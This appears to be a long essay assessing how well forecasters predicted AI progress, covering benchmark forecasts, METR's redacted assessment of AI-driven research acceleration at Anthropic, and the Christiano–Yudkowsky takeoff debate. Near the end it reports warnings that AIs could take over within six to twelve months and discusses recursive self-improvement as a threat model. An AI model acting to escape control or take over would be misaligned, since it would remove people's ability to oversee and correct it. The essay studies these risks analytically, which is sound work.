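A survey about 2025 had a better result. The AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to predict where several measures would stand at the end of the year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes:

| Measure | When forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
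| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts' score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
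| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact and one was too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 model raised some of the starting scores (to 24% on FrontierMath, for example), so some respondents didn't have to extrapolate as far.

These forecasters were readier than most people to predict rapid progress. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. But that half were no more accurate than the rest, which suggests that believing in short timelines wasn't enough to make someone a good forecaster.

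The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, for two reasons. The starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but Epoch AI later put the year-end total at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, so old data explains a factor of about 1.2. The remaining factor of about 1.6 comes from growth. Revenue rose 4.8-fold, so even this unusually bullish group underestimated commercial demand.

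### The expert panel

Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel were further off. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel's experts predicted the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The paper that introduced the test, *LiveCodeBench Pro*, had reported that the best model solved none of the hard problems without outside tools. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

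Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* says the question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher, so the forecast for 2026 was too low, and GPT-5.2 reached the score forecast for 2030 about five years early.

The organisers of the benchmark keep changing its problems, and the score comes from a single set from the third quarter of 2025. A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. With so few problems, a model that could solve only 14% of them in the long run would still solve five or more about one time in 20. The question also counts the best score of any model, which makes a lucky high score more likely. The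 result shows that the median was too low, but not that coding ability advanced by five years in a few weeks. The size of the miss is also uncertain, because Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025.

In its survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel predicted the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its results, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven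 months left in the year.

The median expert's forecast was slightly below what METR's long-run growth rate would have produced, although growth had apparently sped up about two years earlier. The survey began 255 days before the end of the year. If horizons had doubled every 196 days over that period, METR's average for the whole series since 2019, the longest would have reached about 3.7 hours. If they had doubled every 89 days, METR's January estimate for models since 2024, it would have reached about 11 hours. METR measured both rates at 50% success, so they may not apply exactly here. Todd, who is also on the panel, predicted 6 hours, which implies a doubling time of roughly 131 days.

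He explains his own misses in a similar way. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read percentage scores too literally and underestimated how fast low scores rise on an S-shaped curve. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 40% by the end of 2025.

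### Unsolved mathematics

Forecasts about unsolved mathematics may turn out to be the furthest off. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions for which a mathematics institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd himself gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

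In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd says full verification could take several years. Nobody can score these forecasts until mathematicians accept either this result or the later claim about the Riemann Hypothesis.

If one of the proofs holds up, the researchers' median forecast will have been 28 years too late, but that gap overstates how surprised they should have been. If the yearly chance were constant and the total chance reached 50% after 30 years, the chance of a proof in the first 21 months would be about 4%. A proof in that time would then be about 4.6 bits of surprise, less than the superforecasters' surprise at olympiad gold. The researchers' answers are medians, so they don't show how much probability the researchers actually put on the early years.

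Forecasters have also been wrong about how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the statistician Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a July 2026 analysis by the Institute suggested AI had matched superforecasters on its set of questions. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time.

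### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some of the best-known forecasts predicted faster progress than has occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent within a few years. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it estimated that the world had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, something the scenario placed two years ahead would take about three. Todd puts the more recent figure at 70–90%, which makes *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts he examined. The group's mid-2026 revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened its timelines slightly.

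Even this scenario underestimated how much the leading AI company would earn. It predicted $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd also notes that the authors presented the scenario as the single most likely course of events and expected the median outcome to come later, so grading it as a median forecast makes them look more overconfident than they were.

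Between 2025 and July 2026, the median Metaculus date for "weakly general AI", meaning one system that passes a fixed list of tests, moved later. The earlier forecasts have not yet been scored, so this change doesn't show that they were wrong. The median could also move later without anyone becoming more sceptical. As with the 20-sided die, forecasters who give an event the same chance every year will push their median date later each year it fails to happen.

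Company leaders and other public figures have a mixed record. AI Forecast Ledger tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI, and by September 2026 it had graded five. Only the prediction that AI would win olympiad gold came true. The four that failed were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, become smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents in 2025. Todd is more favorable to company leaders, saying that events they expected in six months have usually taken six to 18 months. An error of a year could be serious in a rapid takeoff, but many forecasts that put events too late were off by more than that.

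### What kinds of mistake these were

These forecasts were wrong about the date, the rate of progress or the model behind it. A wrong date often results from one of the other two mistakes. We can classify a miss by the correction that would have fixed the forecast.

| Forecast | What happened | Likely type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025: 2.3% to 16% | It happened in July 2025 | Date, perhaps from a wrong model |
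| Best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026: 3 to 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Rate |
| AI company revenue in 2025: $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Rate, and old data |
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard in 2026: 14% | 33% before the year began | Rate, perhaps enlarged by luck |
| *AI 2027*'s pace for 2025 | About 65% of it | Rate, too fast |

The time-horizon and revenue forecasts are the clearest cases. Both would have been accurate if they had assumed a steeper trend, which the recent data available at the time already suggested. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred.

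The olympiad is harder to classify because there was no trend line to correct. The comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* suggest that some people were wrong about how a machine would win. They discussed whether specialised programs could solve geometry problems and inequalities by brute force, and whether one might reach gold in a year with many such problems. A former contestant pointed to 2015, when such a program might have scored 35 points without being able to do the harder kind of combinatorics. Gemini Deep Think got its 35 points as a language model, a kind of system that can do much more than olympiad problems. A forecaster who was right about the specialised programs could still have missed this result.

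None of these cases is a pure model error, since even the superforecasters gave gold a 2.3% chance. The clearest misses were ordinary errors that more data can correct, though the panel had been slow to correct them.

### From missed benchmarks to a missed takeoff

The record of people underestimating AI progress on benchmarks is some evidence that they would also fail to foresee a takeoff, but it is weaker evidence than it seems.

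AI models can improve quickly on benchmarks while the economy hardly changes, and forecasters have done well on the economy so far. Todd says that he and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Christiano measures takeoff by world output, and by that measure these forecasters haven't yet missed anything. Gradualists can also accept every benchmark result above, because they predict rapid and visible improvement in weaker systems. Scores that beat expectations are evidence that AI is arriving sooner than people thought, not that it is arriving without precursors.

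The choice of questions affects the direction of the errors. Researchers design benchmarks that current models fail, and developers then work to raise the scores, so forecasters who underrate that effort will repeatedly guess too low. A list of prominent public promises has the opposite bias, because extreme predictions attract attention. Broader samples give a more balanced result. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* examined the survey of 352 researchers that Yudkowsky cited, which covered 32 milestones, and judged that the experts had been about right overall. The researchers did worse when AI Impacts repeated the survey in mid-2022. A few months before ChatGPT appeared, they expected AI to need years to write a good high-school history essay.

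The misses are also related, so they can't count as separate pieces of evidence. On the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, the experts gave the actual outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved. If they had been independent, multiplying the four ratios would give 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, or six bits of evidence. If they amounted to a single observation, the evidence would be nearer 1.5 bits, or about 3 to 1. The results of Steinhardt's contest, the tournament and the later panel can't be added together as independent evidence either, because the same underlying trend drove all three.

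In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-run risks. The most accurate quarter held no distinctive view of those risks, so we also can't simply rely on the best performers to tell us about takeoff.

A narrower version of the inference holds despite these objections. In both the time-horizon and revenue forecasts, people gave too little weight to the most recent growth. This habit is sensible in ordinary years, because unusually fast growth often returns to the average, but it would make forecasters underestimate progress during an intelligence explosion, when the growth rate would keep rising. A panel that needs two years to accept that growth has sped up would still be using the old rate when a one-year takeoff ended.

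Panels might adjust faster when the evidence is more dramatic. Many forecasters revised their timelines in November 2026 after a METR report, and Christiano said very rapid progress could come soon. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed with the direction of the changes but complained that much of the evidence had been available for months.

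## Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, and who expected it

The METR report behind those revisions covers only Anthropic. METR staff worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether its models were improving faster than they used to, and whether AI was the reason. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers "well-specified tasks", where it is clear what counts as success.

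Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant and couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". Gradualists expect this kind of partial speed-up. It counts against the version of Yudkowsky's argument in which AI hardly helps with research until it can do all the research itself. But the size of the speed-up surprised several people who study AI progress closely, including some who had long warned of an intelligence explosion.

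### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on unreleased models, training, staffing and the use of AI agents. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free. METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

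Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose the removals but couldn't restore the evidence. Even with access to the evidence, researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

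Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

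METR disclosed some other reasons for caution. Halfway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. None of this clearly means the estimate is too high or too low, but people outside Anthropic have to take much of the estimate on trust.

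### How large the speed-up was

The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers the uncertainty within one way of analysing the scores. When METR tried other reasonable ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, a year would bring about as much progress as 13 months at the old rate, a difference few forecasters would notice.

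The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make those models a misleading comparison.

A slow starting period could also inflate the result. Suppose Anthropic's scores rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period and by 19 a year afterwards. If bad luck slowed the earlier period and the company's normal rate was 12, the true acceleration would be about 1.6 times instead of 1.9 times. METR listed an unusually slow baseline among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration.

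METR's estimate might also be too high because the AECI relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on open-ended work. Anthropic's models are also running out of room to improve on many of the benchmarks. But METR said the estimate might instead be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data and the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

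Naam's objection is also about the difference between benchmarks and real work. In September, before METR published its findings, he judged that results on OpenAI's real research tasks had stayed flat while benchmark scores rose. If he is right, the indexes overstate how much closer AI has come to replacing researchers. But AI can save a researcher a great deal of time without being able to finish a whole project, so flat results on complete research tasks are better evidence against full automation soon than against the assisted speed-up that METR reports.

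### Was AI the cause?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration in October 2026, perhaps about 80%, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. It thought that other factors had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since.

METR was confident that the faster progress was not caused by faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. Anthropic's training runs were already growing before October 2025, so they could explain the faster progress only if their growth had sped up. METR had Anthropic's figures on this, but the public can't check them.

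If training compute kept growing at its old rate, other sources of progress had to speed up by more than the total did. Suppose half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from larger training runs and half from better methods. For total progress to become 1.9 times as fast, better methods would have to arrive 2.8 times as fast. This helps explain why METR wrote that a marked acceleration would be surprising. Given diminishing returns and the reliance on more computing power, something else would probably have to increase enormously for that to happen.

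Research labour is the obvious candidate, because AI can add to it without a company hiring anyone. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was twice the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

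Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a similar survey's sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions. It also cited its own earlier research showing that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

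Lines of code are easier to count, but they have similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June that each engineer was contributing eight times as many lines of code a day as in earlier years, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), writing at METR, calculated that the increase still implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming each line was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

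Even a large gain in labour brings a smaller gain in progress, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has modelled this by making the speed of software progress proportional to

labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

With computing power held fixed, his equation gives the following results:

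| Increase in effective labour | Increase in the speed of software progress |
|---|---|
| 2 times, the level Kwa thought researchers had passed | 1.5 times |
| 3.5 times | 2 times |
| 6 times, roughly what staff reported with Mythos 5 | 2.7 times |
| 12 times, what staff reported in October | 3.9 times |

These are immediate effects, before later ideas become harder to find. They show that METR's estimate could be about right even if employees are exaggerating their gains several-fold.

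In practice, computing power for research doesn't stay fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but experiments use computing power too. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls to less than half once this extra computing power for research is included.

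Greenblatt's equation roughly explains why. In it, doubling both effective labour and computing power doubles software progress, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that 55% to METR's 80% gives 44%.

Whether AI deserves credit for the extra computing power is partly a matter of definition, since the company might not have bought it without AI's help. But the distinction matters because a company can run better software on the computers it already has, while it needs money, chips and electricity to keep enlarging its experiments. If more of the acceleration came from computing power, it will be harder to sustain and easier for outsiders to see coming. Tadepalli thinks this also strengthens the case for regulating research compute.

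METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress within the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information, and it wasn't confident in its latest view. Anthropic redacted the details, so this is one of the hardest parts of the report to check.

### Why insiders and outsiders saw different trends

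In its public risk report, published in August, Anthropic described AI's boost to its research as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

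The public wording was consistent with 1.97, but also with 1.2. METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to how much AI speeds up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

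Outsiders also couldn't see the newest models. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. The document released with Claude Haiku 5.5 had estimated an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included data from newer, unreleased models.

Someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump. Anthropic had reported that an early version of Claude Mythos was 5.8 points above the company's previous trend on the AECI, but the next public model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about one point above the same line. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discussed explanations for the jump that did not involve AI doing research. Mythos might have used more computing power than Anthropic's trend implied, in which case later models could return to a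 slower pace. Anthropic might also have tuned Mythos to the company's own benchmarks. METR's finding about training compute makes the first explanation less likely for the acceleration as a whole, though it could still be true of Mythos.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says he always doubted the single-jump account but that it was a valid reading of the public models. Once the internal models are included, he thinks it no longer fits. (He is the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, and RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves its own successors.)

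A delay between training and release can postpone when outsiders see a change of slope, and a growing delay can hide the change completely. In this invented example, a company's best model gains one index point a month until month 0 and two points a month afterwards. In one case, the public gets each model six months late. In the other, the delay starts at six months and grows by half a month every month, perhaps because the company becomes more cautious about releases.

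| Month | Best internal model | Best public model, constant delay | Best public model, growing delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 94 | 94 |
| 6 | 112 | 100 | 97 |
| 12 | 124 | 112 | 100 |
| 18 | 136 | 124 | 106 |
| 24 | 148 | 136 | 112 |

With a constant delay, outsiders see the faster rate six months after insiders do. With a growing delay, they see progress slow to half its usual rate for a year and then return to normal, although the rate inside the company doubled at month 0 and has stayed doubled. A forecaster who extrapolated from the public models would have misjudged what the company could do, even though they followed the data.

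Adding the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, a small change compared with the uncertainty in either number. Anyone who had accepted the earlier estimate would have learned little from the newer models. The public ECI has also remained fairly steady since reasoning models arrived, though it can fail to show a speed-up at a company that started out behind.

Outsiders could also look at revenue, though it was ambiguous evidence. In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times, which Todd thought was probably the fastest growth ever for a company of its size. But some of that growth came from taking market share from OpenAI. He wanted to see whether it would continue once Anthropic had most of the market, because only growth beyond that point would imply an acceleration for AI as a whole.

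### Who was surprised

In April, Greenblatt responded to Anthropic's claim that its staff were about four times as productive with Mythos. He took this to mean that AI was as useful as having every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he called a gain that large very unlikely and said he would radically shorten his timelines if he believed it.

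thezvi reports that Greenblatt expected AI progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. How far off this was depends on which later figure we compare it with. METR's 1.9 includes causes other than AI. If AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Using Tadepalli's upper limit of half, the figure would be 1.45. Using METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers and giving AI 80% of the credit, it would be 1.3, at the top of Greenblatt's range.

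His forecast was therefore too low by METR's main estimate, but it could still turn out to be nearly right. A range without probabilities can't be scored in bits.

Kokotajlo's case is more striking because he had helped write *AI 2027*, which describes AI speeding up its own development. thezvi writes that benchmark trends and other observations accelerated in ways that Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance. If he gave that probability to a well-defined event, seeing it happen would carry 4.6 bits of surprise. But this second-hand account doesn't define the event clearly. It could be one index doubling its rate, several trends speeding up at once, or either of these happening by a certain date. A forecaster might reasonably give those very different probabilities.

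After the report came out, Kokotajlo said that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". He added that, if METR was right, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. This comparison covers only how much AI is speeding up research, and the scenario could still have been too fast about other things, as his group found when it graded the scenario's predictions for 2025.

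His group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could take over AI research, and of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work. Eli Lifland, another member, had expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in about 2030, but his median moved to 2027 after METR's report. Everyone who took part in the group's revision now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave the Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They assumed nobody would substantially slow development on purpose. Lifland said METR's report had influenced them more than any other source.

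A shift of about three years after one report can be coherent, even if it looks excessive, because conservation of expected evidence allows large changes of mind when the evidence was unlikely. Suppose someone had given a report like METR's a 4% chance of appearing and, if it did appear, would give a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. That possibility would have added only two percentage points to their earlier probability of arrival by then, so they could have been quite confident of a later date.

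thezvi's complaint is that the evidence wasn't unlikely. He made only minor changes to his own views and found it surprising that so many people, including METR, were surprised. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was accelerating their research. Six weeks before METR's report, the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 had put the acceleration at no less than 1.5 times. He asked what people had expected an inside report to say.

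He is right that much of the evidence was public. Someone who had heard 1.5 and then 1.7 shouldn't have changed their forecast much on hearing 1.9. But forecasters had some reason to discount those figures, because they came from a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might reward it for rapid progress. METR's report supplied an outside judgement, so forecasters who had doubted the earlier estimates could reasonably raise their own and trust Anthropic's figures more. Anthropic's August report turned out to have underestimated the acceleration, although people usually suspect companies of exaggerating.

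Mowshowitz's claim to have expected the result is also hard to score without a probability recorded in advance. His forecast is somewhat less extreme than Lifland's. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 at slightly under 50%, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Christiano's new forecast

Christiano gave three days of talks about the situation in November 2026 and an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to thezvi's summary, Christiano predicts that AI is on course for very rapid progress very soon and that AIs could take over within six to 12 months. Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

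This is a large change in urgency for someone associated with "slow" takeoff, but it mostly fits his account of how a takeoff works. A gradual takeoff can still be short, and he had expected AI to speed up research while people were still contributing, which is what METR found.

An AI takeover that soon would count more heavily against his economic predictions. In 2021, he thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Nothing like that has happened yet, so growth would have to rise very sharply within months. If it didn't, the takeoff would be fast in the sense that weaker AI hadn't had large economic effects first. Even that would surprise him only mildly, because he had put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own measure of output, at roughly 30%.

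His new forecast is also a warning about what could "potentially" happen, not a claim that it is the most likely outcome. Someone could accept the warning, put the chance of a takeover within a year at 10%, and still expect the economy to accelerate first. The November forecast clearly revises his timing, but whether it revises his gradualism depends on what he now expects to happen to the economy before AI becomes powerful enough to take over.

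### Hidden data, a wrong parameter or a wrong model

Secrecy explains part of the surprise, especially earlier in the year. An outsider who read Anthropic's August report couldn't have known that one internal indicator was already at 1.97. But by November, Anthropic had published estimates of at least 1.5 and then 1.7. The main thing still hidden was the explanation for these numbers, which METR has seen but most forecasters haven't.

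Greenblatt's error, if it was one, looks like a single wrong parameter, which he could correct without changing his view of how AI research works. In his equation, AI adds to research labour, which speeds up progress. With computing power fixed, his forecast that progress would be 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast implies that AI multiplied effective labour by about 1.3 to 1.6. Doubling the speed of progress would require multiplying effective labour by 3.5.

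METR's surprise is closer to a model error, but doesn't quite qualify. Its staff had expected diminishing returns and a dependence on training compute to prevent a marked acceleration. But they hadn't ruled one out, and in May METR had criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it. Most of the people on the project changed their minds within weeks of seeing contrary evidence.

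Kokotajlo's 4% may have been too low, but it gave the right model some probability. Anyone who extended the public trend and gave AI-driven acceleration no chance would have the most to explain, but none of the forecasters named here did that.

Most of the November surprise seems to have come from forecasters underestimating a feedback loop they already knew about, and secrecy delayed the correction. This assumes METR's estimate is roughly right. METR still considers an acceleration of 1.3 times plausible. If later data support that figure, Greenblatt's forecast will have been close and many of the November revisions will have gone too far.

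## Observations that would favour one view over the other

METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic favours one side of the takeoff dispute only if the two sides gave it different probabilities. Christiano holds the precursor view, that weaker AI will have large, visible effects before very powerful AI exists. Yudkowsky holds the threshold view, that there will be little useful warning before AI passes some point and improves abruptly.

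In this invented example, an observer thinks the two views are equally likely. The precursor view implies an 80% chance of at least one year of visible acceleration before AI can do all AI research, and the threshold view implies a 30% chance. If such a year occurs, the probability of the precursor view rises to 80/(80+30), or about 73%. If AI becomes able to do all AI research without such a year, it falls to 20/(20+70), or about 22%.

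The result depends heavily on the assumed probabilities. If the threshold view implied 60% instead of 30%, the same year of acceleration would move the observer only to 57:43. People also have to choose these numbers before they know what happened; otherwise they can adjust them to suit the side they already prefer.

A report of acceleration is weaker evidence than acceleration itself. Suppose investigators would report an acceleration 90% of the time if it was real and 20% of the time if it wasn't. The chance of such a report is then 76% on the precursor view and 41% on the threshold view. Starting from even odds, the report would shift the odds to 65:35 in favour of the precursor view, compared with 73:27 if the acceleration were known to be real.

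### Where the two views disagree

| Observation | Precursor view | Threshold view | How well it separates them | Where to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic effects before AI does all AI research | Large | Small, with output near its old trend | Strongly if they appear, weakly while they don't | National accounts, AI revenue, chip investment |
| Largest single jump in an index | Months of earlier progress, perhaps a year or two | Many years of earlier progress | Strongly if a huge jump appears, weakly otherwise | ECI, AECI, time horizons |
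| Leader's margin over rivals | Short, and shrinking as the field grows | One project pulls far ahead | Moderately | Each company's best model, released or not |
| Time taken by successive doublings | Shortens while people still do much of the research | Steady, then collapses | Moderately | Software efficiency with computing power held fixed |
| Forecasts made just before an advance | Substantial probability | Low probability | Weakly for one advance, strongly for many | Dated forecasts from panels and platforms |

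A year without a huge jump is only weak evidence against the threshold view, because even on that view a jump is unlikely in any particular year. Suppose a jump worth five years of earlier progress has a 1% chance of happening next year on the precursor view and a 5% chance on the threshold view. If we start out thinking the two views equally likely, seeing such a jump would raise the probability of the threshold view to 83%, while a year without one would lower it only to 49%.

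A company can also produce a one-off jump by enlarging its models unusually fast. Todd noted that Claude Mythos cost about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggested it was about five times as large.

Economic effects would be the clearest evidence for the precursor view, but so far they are ambiguous. Purchases made by AI agents grew 80-fold in three months, according to thezvi, but from too small a base to affect the overall economy. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi reports that the interview also covered why AI revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. Companies might be short of chips or have fewer customers left to win from rivals, and either explanation would be compatible with the precursor view. If revenue growth kept slowing because customers had no use for much more capable models, that would fit the threshold view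 better.

The length of leads among public models mildly favours the precursor view. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023, but Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted only a little over three months. Leads would shorten if fewer large advantages were left to discover as the field grew. However, a company could have a longer lead with models it hasn't released. A new lead of a year or more would be harder to reconcile with the precursor view than GPT-4's was, because companies now spend so much more on AI.

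Successive doublings could also get shorter for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. OpenAI's models improved much faster in 2026 on the company's main measure of training progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. The companies may differ, or one of these judgements may be wrong. Measuring how much less computing power developers need each year to reach a fixed level of performance would remove the effect of larger computers, but not of more staff or more experiments.

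### What the surge in mathematics shows

The recent advances in mathematics are a useful test because each side can cite part of them as evidence. Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began once it switched to a better base model. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's view that AI brought more mathematical advances in October than the previous decade had.

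Scores on FrontierMath had been rising for over a year by then, so there were precursors. But proofs of new results, the output mathematicians care about, went from very few to very many within a short time. I count this as moderate evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that smooth measures don't show when an ability will arrive, and as weak evidence about takeoff as a whole.

To judge whether forecasters were surprised, we would need the probabilities they gave in September for a month like October. The surveys that put a major proof decades away are too old for this. An insider's general optimism isn't enough either, because it can't be scored like a probability. For example, The Decoder reported in April that Pachocki had called recent progress "surprisingly slow" and promised big leaps.

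Christiano asks what would happen if machine learning had a similar surge. He describes the field as messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power, but says it gets more attention and investment. The surge would fit his account of takeoff if AI had already visibly sped up research for several years, but would fit Yudkowsky's better if AI's contribution had stayed small until then.

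### Evidence that separates the views poorly

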